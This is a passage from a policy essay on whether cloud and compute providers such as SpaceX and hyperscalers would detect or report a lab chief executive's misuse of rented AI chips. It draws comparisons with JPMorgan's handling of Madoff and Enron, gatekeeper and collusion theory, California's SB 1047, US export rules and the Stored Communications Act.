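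The rent has since become hard for SpaceX to give up. The customer reported to be Anthropic supplied 19.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5 per cent, about $5 billion, in the third. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) puts its full fee at $920 million a month from October. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to the two companies. That is well above Anthropic's third-quarter share, but it is plausible at the new rates, because the two would together pay about $4 billion a month, while everything else SpaceX sells brought in roughly $3.2 billion a month in the third quarter.

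Because of this, SpaceX's June argument that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic looks outdated. SpaceX also argued that it could easily find new customers, which may still be true while chips are scarce. But few companies can pay $3.1 billion a month, and those that can might hesitate to rent from a company that had just cut off its largest customer.

Unlike Amazon and Google, SpaceX is not reported to own shares in Anthropic, so a fall in the lab's share price would not directly cost it anything. In the earlier invented example, acting cost a shareholder $21 billion, so keeping quiet was cheaper if the chance of a plot was below 26 per cent. If SpaceX lost two months' rent before it found new tenants, acting would cost it $6.2 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent with the other invented values unchanged. On money alone, a landlord with no shares has less reason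 to keep quiet than an investor does, even when the rent is very high.

### What rivalry adds to the sum

Rivalry lowers the cost of acting further, possibly below zero. If Anthropic's customers moved to Grok during a shutdown and brought SpaceX $8 billion in profit, the cost of acting (A in the earlier rule) would be 6.2 − 8, or minus $1.8 billion. SpaceX would then gain by cutting off Anthropic even if it were certain that the lab was innocent.

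The $8 billion is probably too high, because many customers would choose OpenAI or Google instead. In November, Musk reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). If he meant it, he thinks SpaceX earns more when a rival succeeds than it would if the rival failed. That could change if Grok improved or chips became so scarce that SpaceX wanted all of them.

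A contract can reduce the temptation by making a mistaken cut-off expensive. If SpaceX owed Anthropic $10 billion for suspending it without good cause, SpaceX would expect to lose less money by staying silent whenever it put the chance of misuse below about 9 per cent. It would then need some evidence before acting, though much less than an investor such as Amazon would. A no-fault exit has no such penalty. SpaceX told the regulator that either side could use it "without adverse contractual consequences", so a provider with a bad motive wouldn't need a pretext if it was willing to wait.

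### A willing watchman, or an untrustworthy one

There is a good case for a lab renting its computing power from a rival. SpaceX trains its own models, so its engineers know how a frontier lab normally uses tens of thousands of chips. They might find a block reserved for the private use of the lab's chief executive odd sooner than a general cloud company would. SpaceX also has no investment in Anthropic to protect. Musk has shown he is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, whereas an ordinary cloud company would be very reluctant to embarrass such a large customer.

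But the same rivalry would make an accusation from SpaceX even easier to dismiss than one from Amazon or Google, which own shares in the lab that would lose value. A rival that found a real plot might also prefer to keep it secret and use it. It could ask the lab's chief executive for higher fees or a copy of the model in return for silence, which would amount to joining the plot. A lab that distrusts its host can also run its most sensitive work elsewhere, so the chief executive could put her project on Amazon's machines, where nobody is looking for an excuse to accuse her.

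So far, Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed much more often than SpaceX's conduct. When someone on X suggested in July that he could "kill" the lab, Musk replied that he had been wrong about it and "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). That promise is hard to reconcile with his claim in May, since taking back so many chips at short notice would hurt Anthropic. By November he was mocking the lab again, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports. Between May and November, SpaceX rented Anthropic more and more computing power.

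This suggests that rent has influenced SpaceX more than rivalry has. We can infer little from it about how SpaceX would respond to evidence of a crime, because nobody has reported that SpaceX found any. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of surviving two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. He said the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision". SpaceX's share structure lets Musk elect a majority of its directors, so the board is poorly placed to overrule him, whether he decides to take the computing power back or to leave it with Anthropic.

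A rival is therefore more useful for raising suspicions than for judging them. Requiring the host to take its evidence to one of the lab's independent directors before acting would matter even more for SpaceX than for an ordinary cloud company, because the director would not need to trust Musk's motives. An emergency suspension might still be necessary, but it could lapse after a few days unless the director confirmed it. SpaceX would still have a reason to look for misuse, but it would find it harder to shut down a competitor on its word alone.

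Such an arrangement would protect the public from misuse at Anthropic but not at SpaceX's own lab. Grok runs in SpaceX's data centres, so the company that would notice strange activity on the chips would also have to explain it, and the same chief executive is in charge of both the data centres and the lab.

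## Banks that noticed fraud: JPMorgan and Madoff, Enron's lenders

Banks are in a similar position to a compute owner with a partner lab. They see their clients' money move, earn fees from those clients and sometimes invest alongside them. When a client is found to have committed fraud, investigators can obtain the bank's emails and learn what its staff suspected and when. JPMorgan did not report its doubts about the financier Bernard Madoff to US authorities. A few years earlier, JPMorgan and Citigroup had helped the energy company Enron disguise loans.

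### What JPMorgan's staff suspected

Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion with his firm, which had about $300 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014), an agreement in which the bank admitted a statement of facts, about $150 billion had passed through Madoff's accounts there since 1986. None of it bought the shares and options he had promised his clients, so the payments were evidence against him.

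The first warning came in the 1990s. Almost every day, Madoff wrote a cheque from a second bank to a very rich JPMorgan client and covered it with money from JPMorgan. The client then sent a similar sum back to Madoff's JPMorgan account. Because cheques take time to clear, the loop made Madoff's balance look larger than it was, and JPMorgan paid him too much interest. In 1996 the second bank concluded that the transfers had no legitimate purpose, reported Madoff to the authorities and closed his account. Its staff say they told JPMorgan about the closure. JPMorgan made its client pay back the extra interest but let the transfers continue. The client had a $2.3 billion portfolio and his own office at the bank, which expected about $15 million in fees from his estate.

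The loop then ran entirely through JPMorgan and grew to $6.8 billion in December 2001 alone. The other bank had enforced the rules and lost the business to JPMorgan, which was laxer. Microsoft reportedly lost Israeli military work to Amazon and Google in a similar way. The other bank's report to the authorities seems to have achieved little, since Madoff continued his fraud for another 12 years.

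Other people at JPMorgan also had doubts. In 1998 a fund manager thought Madoff's returns might be too good to be true and advised against looking into him further as an investment. In 2007 the private bank considered placing customers' money with him but dropped the idea after hearing that he would not meet its staff. Nobody told the anti-money-laundering department about these doubts. The banker in charge of Madoff's accounts had to certify regularly that the relationship met the bank's standards. That banker thought the accounts held tens of millions of dollars for rent and other routine expenses, but from about 2005 they held well over $1 billion.

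In January 2007 JPMorgan's monitoring software raised an alert because Madoff's main account had received $757 million in a day, 27 times its recent average. Investigators tried to open his know-your-customer file, the bank's record of who a client is and what it does, but got an error message. They looked at his firm's website and closed the alert, noting that the payments did not seem unusual for the account. This was true only in the sense that the account had served a fraud for two decades, so fraudulent payments were normal for it. Data-centre software that compares a tenant with its own past would have the same weakness, and would treat a private block of chips as normal if a lab's chief executive had always had one.

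### JPMorgan takes out its own money

JPMorgan was more careful when its own capital was at risk. From 2006 a trading desk in London sold products linked to Madoff's returns. To cover its obligations, the desk invested in feeder funds, which collected money from investors and passed it to Madoff. In June 2007 the desk asked to raise the bank's possible loss to about $1.14 billion, expecting $55–70 million in revenue. The chief risk officer refused unless Madoff let the bank inspect his firm, writing that "we don't do $1 bio trust me deals". At lunch that day, a colleague told him that people suspected a Ponzi scheme. The colleague had read an article about it, which a junior employee looked for but couldn't find. Madoff never allowed the inspection, and the officer capped the bank's possible loss at $250 million.

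Executives from the New York team that handled Madoff's accounts had joined the risk committee's meeting by phone. The people worried about fraud and the people who could look at his payments were on the same call, but nobody checked whether he was buying any shares. A cloud company could make the same mistake even if its investment and data-centre teams met every week, unless somebody had the job of comparing what the teams knew.

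In October 2008, as JPMorgan cut its hedge fund exposure because of the financial crisis, an analyst in London tried to find out whether Madoff's assets existed. The analyst reported on 16 October that neither the bank nor the feeder funds could verify them, that Madoff used a small, unknown accounting firm, and that staff at one fund seemed almost scared of him. On 29 October the bank named Madoff's firm as its main suspect in a report to Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. It wrote that his returns were probably too good to be true and that it was withdrawing money as a result.

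| Date in 2008 | What happened | Balance in Madoff's accounts at JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| August | The balance reached its peak | $5.6bn |
| 16 October | The analyst sent the memo | $3.7bn |
| 29 October | The bank reported Madoff in Britain | $3.0bn |
| Five business days later | The bank was still processing withdrawals | $0.55bn |
| 11 December | The FBI arrested Madoff | $0.23bn |

Between the start of October and the arrest, JPMorgan reduced its position in the feeder funds from about $369 million to $81 million. It lost about $40 million in the collapse, when it could have lost $250 million. The general retreat from hedge funds explains part of the reduction, and the desk had asked to withdraw the first $78 million before the analyst finished the memo. But the bank told the British agency that it had withdrawn the money because of its suspicions.

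JPMorgan told the US authorities nothing until after Madoff's arrest. The London compliance officer who had filed the British report rang the head of the bank's US anti-money-laundering programme, failed to reach him and did not try anyone else there. A senior compliance officer in the US received the memo and discussed it with colleagues in a hallway. One of them found press articles from 2001 that questioned Madoff's returns. Their age reassured the senior officer, who assumed that regulators would have looked into the matter since. Madoff was arrested 43 days after the British report, about as long as the chief executive in the scenario needs for her whole project.

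### A legal duty and a late penalty

JPMorgan had a legal duty to report its suspicions about Madoff. The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to report a transaction to the Treasury if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves illegal funds or has no lawful purpose. They must also run a programme to detect money laundering. The prosecutor Preet Bharara stressed in his prepared remarks that this is a legal requirement backed by criminal penalties (Bharara 2014, in *United States v. JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A.*).

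In January 2014 JPMorgan forfeited $1.7 billion, about eight times the $210 million it had avoided losing. The government planned to distribute the money to Madoff's victims. Prosecutors charged the bank with two felonies but agreed to drop the case after two years if it kept to the deal. Better Markets' *JPMorgan strikes deal over Madoff* (2014) reports that the bank's settlements cost more than $2 billion in total and that no individuals would face charges. But both felony charges were for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, so a company without legal duties like those in the Act could have done the same and faced neither charge.

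Bharara said in the Justice Department's announcement that JPMorgan "connected the dots when it mattered to its own profit". This is fair, but greed does not fully explain the bank's silence in 2008. The global head of its equities business told compliance staff that Madoff was not an important client to him and that he supported telling regulators in both countries. The bank stayed silent even though speaking up would have cost it little, which the decision rule for Anthropic's investors would not predict. Probably several people each did a small part of the job and assumed that someone else would finish it. The same confusion could arise at a hyperscaler, which would also have a strong financial reason not to resolve it if the lab were a partner.

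### How Enron's lenders joined in

Enron was a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. It reported profits on some assets before it had received the cash, and it feared that analysts would notice the gap. Enron would have had to report an ordinary loan as debt. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2003), JPMorgan and Citigroup instead lent it money in forms that it could report as cash from its business operations.

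JPMorgan used a type of trade called a prepay. In a normal prepay, the buyer pays now for gas that the seller will deliver later, and each side takes a risk on the price. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan Chase Simultaneously Settles Charges for $135 Million* explains how the bank removed that risk. With invented figures, the arrangement worked roughly as follows:

1. JPMorgan gives $100 million to Mahonia, a company it controls, and Mahonia pays it to Enron for gas to be delivered in a year.
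2. Mahonia promises the same gas to JPMorgan.
3. Enron agrees to buy the gas back from JPMorgan in a year for a fixed $106 million.

The gas ends up where it started, so its market price makes no difference. Enron has borrowed $100 million at 6 per cent, but its accounts show a commodity trade.

The SEC alleged that JPMorgan lent Enron about $2.6 billion through seven such deals between December 1997 and September 2001. Enron had told the bank that it needed Mahonia for accounting reasons, and JPMorgan took steps to make Mahonia look independent. The bank regarded the deals as unsecured loans and relied mainly on Enron's credit in deciding whether to make them. Enron also knew that the money was borrowed, but its investors did not.

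Citigroup arranged similar prepays and two other schemes. In Project Nahanni, Enron used a loan to buy Treasury bills, sold them and counted the proceeds as cash from operations. In Project Bacchus, it sold part of its pulp and paper business to an entity that Citigroup had funded with a $194 million loan and $6 million of equity. The SEC found that Citigroup's equity was not really at risk, so the whole sale was a $200 million loan.

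In July 2003 JPMorgan agreed to pay $135 million and Citigroup $101 million in settlements over Enron. Neither bank admitted or denied wrongdoing, so the settlements are weaker evidence than the facts JPMorgan later admitted about Madoff. According to Deseret News' *Enron-linked banks settle charges*, they also agreed to pay New York state and city a combined $50 million, and Manhattan's district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, agreed not to pursue charges. American Banker's *Chase, Citi Style Differences Reflected in Enron Settlements* quotes his complaint that JPMorgan had for a time insisted everything it did was proper.

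Helping Enron hurt its banks financially. Insurance Journal's *J.P. Morgan Settles Surety Cases with All 11 Companies* (2003) reports that JPMorgan recovered about 60 per cent of the $965 million in Enron-related guarantees it held from insurers. It expected a charge of about $400 million, mostly because of this. The Irish Times' *Citigroup, JP Morgan settle with SEC over Enron* reports that a court-appointed examiner recommended moving six banks down the queue of creditors, which put at risk $5 billion they hoped to recover.

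A valued client asked each bank for an unusual loan, specialists designed it, and the bank earned interest. By the seventh prepay, the structure must have seemed routine. The SEC's account does not describe a moment when either bank decided to join a fraud. Clients rarely ask executives openly to join a crime, and most executives would refuse if they did.

A hyperscaler could easily start helping the lab's chief executive through similar requests. Her office might ask it to bill the 20,000 chips through a subsidiary, so that they don't appear in the spending report the lab's board receives. A month later, her office might ask it to call the chips "reserve capacity" in a letter to the lab's auditors. An account manager hoping to renew a contract worth billions might treat both requests as small favours. He would not have joined the plot, since he would know nothing of it, but he would find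 it awkward to start asking questions after signing the letter.

Linda Chatman Thomsen, then the SEC's deputy head of enforcement, said banks should know better than to enter deals whose structure depends solely on how a public company wants its accounts to look. A cloud company could apply the same test to a lab without reading any prompts. If a billing arrangement has no technical purpose and only changes what the lab's board or auditors will see, the cloud company should ask why the lab wants it.

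### When a gatekeeper can stop a wrong

Legal scholars had asked what makes a good gatekeeper well before either scandal. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out four conditions for making one liable when it fails to withhold its service from a wrongdoer:

- ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoer enough
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene
- the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier
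- the law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A lab chief executive's plot to control a legislature clearly meets the first condition, because the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to choose the prosecutors. It probably meets the second, since a hyperscaler with a large stake in the lab may prefer to stay silent. Prevention is less certain. Madoff still had JPMorgan when another bank closed his account, and a lab that rents from several clouds can likewise turn to another provider. But very few companies have 20,000 suitable chips to spare, so a warning shared among them could work better than one shared among thousands of banks. Detection is the most doubtful, because usage records are easy to collect but show little about the purpose of the work.

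Even if a gatekeeper could help, holding it liable may not be worthwhile. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that such liability is justified only if it makes deterrence more cost-effective than punishing the wrongdoers and their companies alone, and that this is very hard to demonstrate. If a plot against a legislature succeeded, though, it might be impossible to punish the culprits afterwards.

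### The price of hidden evidence

The economist Jean Tirole modelled a related problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner employs a supervisor to watch an agent, such as a worker or manager. The supervisor sometimes finds firm evidence about the agent and sometimes finds nothing. She cannot forge evidence, but she can hide it and claim she found nothing. If the evidence would cost the agent money, he may pay her to hide it. To prevent this, the owner has to pay her at least as much for reporting the evidence as the agent would pay her to hide it.

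In practice, a bribe loses some of its value because the two have to disguise it, and the supervisor may get caught. Let V be what the agent gains from concealment, k the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor, R her reward for reporting, p the chance that someone discovers the hidden evidence, and P her penalty if they do. A bribe can make both of them better off when

kV > R + pP.

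Suppose a warehouse manager would lose $1 million if the owner saw an inspector's evidence. The owner pays the inspector $200,000 for such evidence. A bribe is worth only 60 per cent of its face value to her, and if she takes one, she has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and losing $1 million. The manager could offer up to $1 million, which would be worth $600,000 to her. Hiding the evidence would cost her the $200,000 reward plus an expected penalty of $100,000, so she would gain by hiding it. Any bribe between $500,000 and $1 million suits both of them. To prevent it, the owner would have to raise the reward to at least $500,000.

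A compute owner's reward for reporting a lab, R, is roughly zero, and may even be negative, since a report could cost the owner rent. The lab's chief executive can also buy the owner's silence with the lab's money instead of her own. If she orders another $2 billion of computing, the owner earns $400 million in profit, and she hardly needs to disguise the order because labs buy more computing all the time. If the owner had a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion, more than twice what JPMorgan forfeited over Madoff, to make silence unprofitable.

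Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore this risk if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise the owner has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for producing evidence and her pay for an empty report. A lab could similarly limit monitoring in advance, through a contract that restricts what its compute owner logs. The lab might want this for honest reasons, such as protecting its trade secrets, and neither side would need to have a particular misuse in mind.

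Tirole's assumption that evidence cannot be forged fits data centres poorly. The hyperscaler can show that chips switched from training to inference, but a plot is only one possible explanation. Rewarding compute owners for reporting suspicions would give a rival such as SpaceX even more reason to exaggerate them.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Banks exposed none of the large US corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004 in the best-known study of the subject, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010). The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. They kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, among others. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron's. The researchers read about 800 news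 articles on each case to identify who first brought it to light. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

The companies themselves revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
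|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who bet on a falling share price | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Others | About 5% |
| Commercial and investment banks | 0% |

The zero for banks is a little misleading. US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has reported a client, so press articles would not usually mention the report. As Dyck and colleagues note, banks may also have turned suspect companies away without telling anyone. Their study also could not include frauds that nobody discovered. Still, lenders know a great deal about their clients, and it is striking that none of them exposed these frauds publicly. A compute owner would probably be just as reluctant to expose a paying customer.

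Auditors and employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. Half of the auditors lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in another way. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

Rewards and duties both seem to help expose fraud. When a company has defrauded the US government, an employee who brings a successful case can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such cases are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after new standards in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, though the scandals at Enron and elsewhere had also frightened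 the profession by then and may explain part of the rise. Dyck and colleagues recommend extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Under the existing scheme, an engineer at a hyperscaler who exposed a plot by lab insiders against a legislature would probably get nothing, because the lab would not have cheated the government out of money.

### Too many reports

A duty to report can also produce too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts explains why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank may be fined for failing to report real money laundering, but a pointless report costs it very little. Higher fines lead banks to report more weakly suspicious transactions, until investigators cannot pick out the important ones. US data fitted this account, and Takáts suggested lower fines or a fee for each report.

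US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full-time for a year. Many reports may still be useful later, because an investigator who already has a suspect can search them by name. But to stop a plot that takes six weeks, somebody has to read the report when it arrives.

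There are so few frontier labs that requiring compute owners to report suspicious activity would not produce millions of reports. It could still produce many useless ones if a hyperscaler protected itself by reporting every large switch from training to inference. Filing a report can also make a company feel that it has done its part. JPMorgan kept processing Madoff's withdrawals after reporting its suspicions about him in Britain.

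### How far a data centre resembles a bank

Banks have advantages over compute owners in detecting wrongdoing. JPMorgan could see who paid Madoff, how much and when, without breaking any promise of privacy. A compute owner normally sees only the amount and type of computing. Bank staff can also learn from thousands of earlier cases of fraud and money laundering, while an engineer looking for a chief executive who is misusing AI to gain political power has no such cases to study.

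JPMorgan failed despite these advantages, which is discouraging. But Madoff and Enron are famous because the banks did so badly. The bank that reported Madoff in 1996 got little public attention, and there may be many more like it. These two cases show how a well-informed company can fail, but not how often this happens.

A compute owner could also more easily give each suspicious customer proper attention. The JPMorgan group that handled Madoff's accounts had 200 to 250 clients, whereas a hyperscaler has a handful of frontier labs as customers. It could assign a few people to each lab to compare the lab's chip use with its accounts and product plans. JPMorgan was able to withdraw most of its $369 million from the feeder funds within weeks. Amazon would find it much harder to sell its $161 billion of Anthropic shares quietly, so it would have a stronger reason either to stop the misuse or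 to hide it.

Outside supervision is the banks' hardest advantage to replace. Banks need a licence, and federal examiners can inspect how they handle suspicious clients. After the Madoff case, JPMorgan also had to send prosecutors quarterly progress reports on its anti-money-laundering controls. Cloud companies need no comparable licence to rent chips to an AI lab, and no examiner routinely checks how they respond when a lab's usage looks odd.

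## The duty California nearly gave compute owners, and the law today

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have given compute owners a small share of the duties that banks have. The bill mainly concerned the developers of very large AI models, who would have had to write safety plans, test their models and hire outside auditors. One short section, on data centres, would have required any company that rented out enough chips to train such a model to identify the customer, keep records and be able to shut off the customer's access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

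### What a data centre would have had to ask

The section covered anyone outside government who ran a "computing cluster". This meant a set of machines that could train AI, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The chips in the scenario each peak at about 10¹⁵, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to qualify. The lab's 200,000 chips would have been twice the minimum if the hyperscaler had networked them together. A small cloud company with 5,000 such chips would have been exempt.

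The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which usually meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. At a third of their peak speed, the lab's chips would perform that many operations in about 17 days, so the hyperscaler would have owed these duties almost all the time. It would have needed written procedures to:

- identify the customer, its source of payment and its business purpose
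- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check both again before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the machines, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines on which the customer trained or ran models.

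The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these as "know your customer" requirements, which oblige a company to verify who a customer is and, in some versions, what the customer is doing. California's version was mostly about identity and did not require the hyperscaler to watch the customer's work or report anything suspicious.

The bill also did not specify when a company had to use its ability to shut a customer down. A company could apparently have complied even if its contract with a customer banned suspension, as the Nimbus contract reportedly does.

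The fines for data-centre operators were small. A first violation of the data-centre section could have brought a fine of up to $50,000 and each later one up to $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. For comparison, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $50,000 every two and a half minutes. A developer whose violation caused harm could have owed 10 per cent of the cost of training the model. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders, which might have worried a large cloud company more than the fines.

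### How the chief executive would have passed

The chief executive's private project would have met every requirement. The hyperscaler already knew the lab and how it paid, and "AI research" is a truthful business purpose for a frontier lab. As under the rescinded federal reporting rule, her project would not have qualified, because she was running a finished model and using too little computing power. Her six-week total is below even the bill's lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for adapting an existing large model.

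The repeated checks could have given the hyperscaler a regular chance to ask what the chips were for. But the bill allowed corporate customers to supply a company contact instead of a named person, so the question would probably have gone to the lab's purchasing department, which reports to the chief executive. The bill also left unclear what counted as a separate use, so a hyperscaler could have argued that a lab holding the same chips for years was using them only once.

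The access logs would have been more valuable, because a prosecutor could have used them to learn when somebody set up the private block and which addresses people administered it from. The logs might also have made a hyperscaler less comfortable staying silent, by making exposure more likely. This effect would probably have been small, because the bill required the hyperscaler to record its checks on the customer but not its suspicions.

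The bill's best tool against insider misuse was in its separate whistleblower section. Developers would have had to run an anonymous reporting channel, also open to contractors' employees who worked on covered models. They would have had to share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors "whose acts or omissions are not implicated". An engineer seconded from the cloud company could have used this channel to reach an independent director without knowing any of them.

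These provisions had weaknesses too. A quarter is twice as long as the chief executive needs. The bill borrowed its definition of a contractor from a labour law on public works, so a company that rents out chips might not have counted as one. The internal channel accepted reports about any breach of the law, but people who went to the authorities were protected only if their report concerned a breach of the developer's safety duties or a risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties, very costly cyberattacks and harms of comparable severity. A court might not have considered a manipulated election comparably severe.

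### The veto and what survived

Most of the argument about the bill concerned AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) notes that leading technology companies and members of Congress from California raised concerns, and that Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more hurtful than helpful". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Critics feared that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from releasing models openly and pre-empt a national policy. After the bill was amended, however, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

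The data-centre section also had a flaw. It would have required the hyperscaler to assess, before each large job, whether the lab meant to train a frontier model. Google and SpaceX sell rival models, so they would have learned from a truthful answer when a competitor's next model was coming. A state agency could have collected the same information without giving it to a competitor.

In his veto message, Newsom instead objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether people used a model in risky settings or for important decisions. He did not discuss data centres, so the veto is little evidence of whether he would have signed that section as a separate bill.

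A year later he signed a narrower law, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It kept the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but dropped the duties for private cluster operators. The hyperscaler in the scenario therefore has no duty under SB 53 to ask the lab anything.

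### Foreign customers get more attention

Federal officials have worried more about foreigners who rent American chips. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out an executive order from the last days of Donald Trump's first term. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Under a later order by Joe Biden, the companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal included audits, notices about warning signs, and civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

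The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's order. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, mentions no final version among the export agency's rules up to mid-2026. The draft would not have applied to an American lab, though it counted generating misinformation as malicious activity, which might have described some of the chief executive's messages to voters.

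Export controls already apply to cloud companies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on them, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips or support if it knows that someone will use them to train an AI model for a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

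In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with a new rule, which it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in one of those countries.

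The hyperscaler therefore has to know where its customers' parent companies are based, which the lab can easily tell it. For insider misuse, the most useful part of these rules is how they define knowledge. Export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The 2025 guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind". A similar rule for insider misuse would make it risky for a hyperscaler to tell its engineers not to concern themselves with how a partner lab uses its chips.

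The government has enforced this standard. Miller & Chevalier describe the case of Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software. Officials alleged that Cadence had reason to know that a Chinese customer was an alias for a military university on a US blacklist. Its lawyers spotted the warning signs and moved to drop the customer, but the company kept exporting to an associated business. Cadence pleaded guilty, and its penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million. As in JPMorgan's handling of Madoff, some employees drew the right conclusion and the company did not fully act on it.

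### No duty to look or report, and often no right to tell

American law lets a compute owner ignore odd usage by a US lab and keep quiet about it. It often forbids the owner from voluntarily telling the authorities what it has noticed.

| Question for the compute owner | US law today | If SB 1047 had passed | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it look for misuse by a domestic lab? | No | Only ask about identity, purpose and plans to train | No general duty |
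| Must it report suspected misuse? | Generally no | No, but give the state its records on request | Yes, if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety |
| May it volunteer usage records to the authorities? | Only under certain exceptions | The same | Yes where it must report; otherwise privacy law and contracts decide |

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 treats cloud computing as a type of hosting service. A host is not liable for illegal material stored by a customer unless the host knows about it and fails to act quickly. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything. But if a host learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or courts. This duty would cover a plan to use force against a parliament, but probably not an effort to gain influence over a legislature with targeted messages.

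In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers. It applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes a hyperscaler well. Such a company may not knowingly give the government records about a customer unless an exception applies, and the number of chips a lab used each day looks like such a record. SpaceX might argue that the Act does not apply when it leases a whole data centre to one lab, because it is not serving the public.

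An emergency exception lets a company disclose records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires immediate disclosure. This would help if the lab's insiders were planning an armed coup or designing a pathogen, but probably not if they were profiling donors and searching election law for weak points. Another exception lets a company disclose records to protect its own rights and property. That fits a case like Storm-2139, where thieves used Microsoft's service without paying, but it fits the chief executive's project less well because she pays for the service.

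If a cloud company's engineers come across customer content by accident and it appears to concern a crime, the company may pass it to the police. The Act has no matching exception for usage records, although they reveal far less. If engineers came across the chief executive's plan by accident, the company could therefore give it to the police more easily than records of her chip use.

Two other exceptions matter more for the scenario. The Act lets the company share records if the customer consents, and it lets the company share usage records with anyone outside government even without consent. So the hyperscaler could show an independent director of the lab what the 20,000 chips were doing. If the board then authorised her to consent on the lab's behalf, the hyperscaler could take the records to prosecutors. The contract might still restrict disclosure outside the lab, but the lab would have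 trouble arguing that its own director was an outsider.

Prosecutors can also demand the records with a subpoena or court order, but they need some reason to ask, and the Act restricts the company best placed to give them one. SB 1047 would not have removed this obstacle, since a state law cannot override a federal one. The attorney general would probably have needed a subpoena for many of the records that the bill required data centres to hand over.

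### When serving a wrongdoer creates liability

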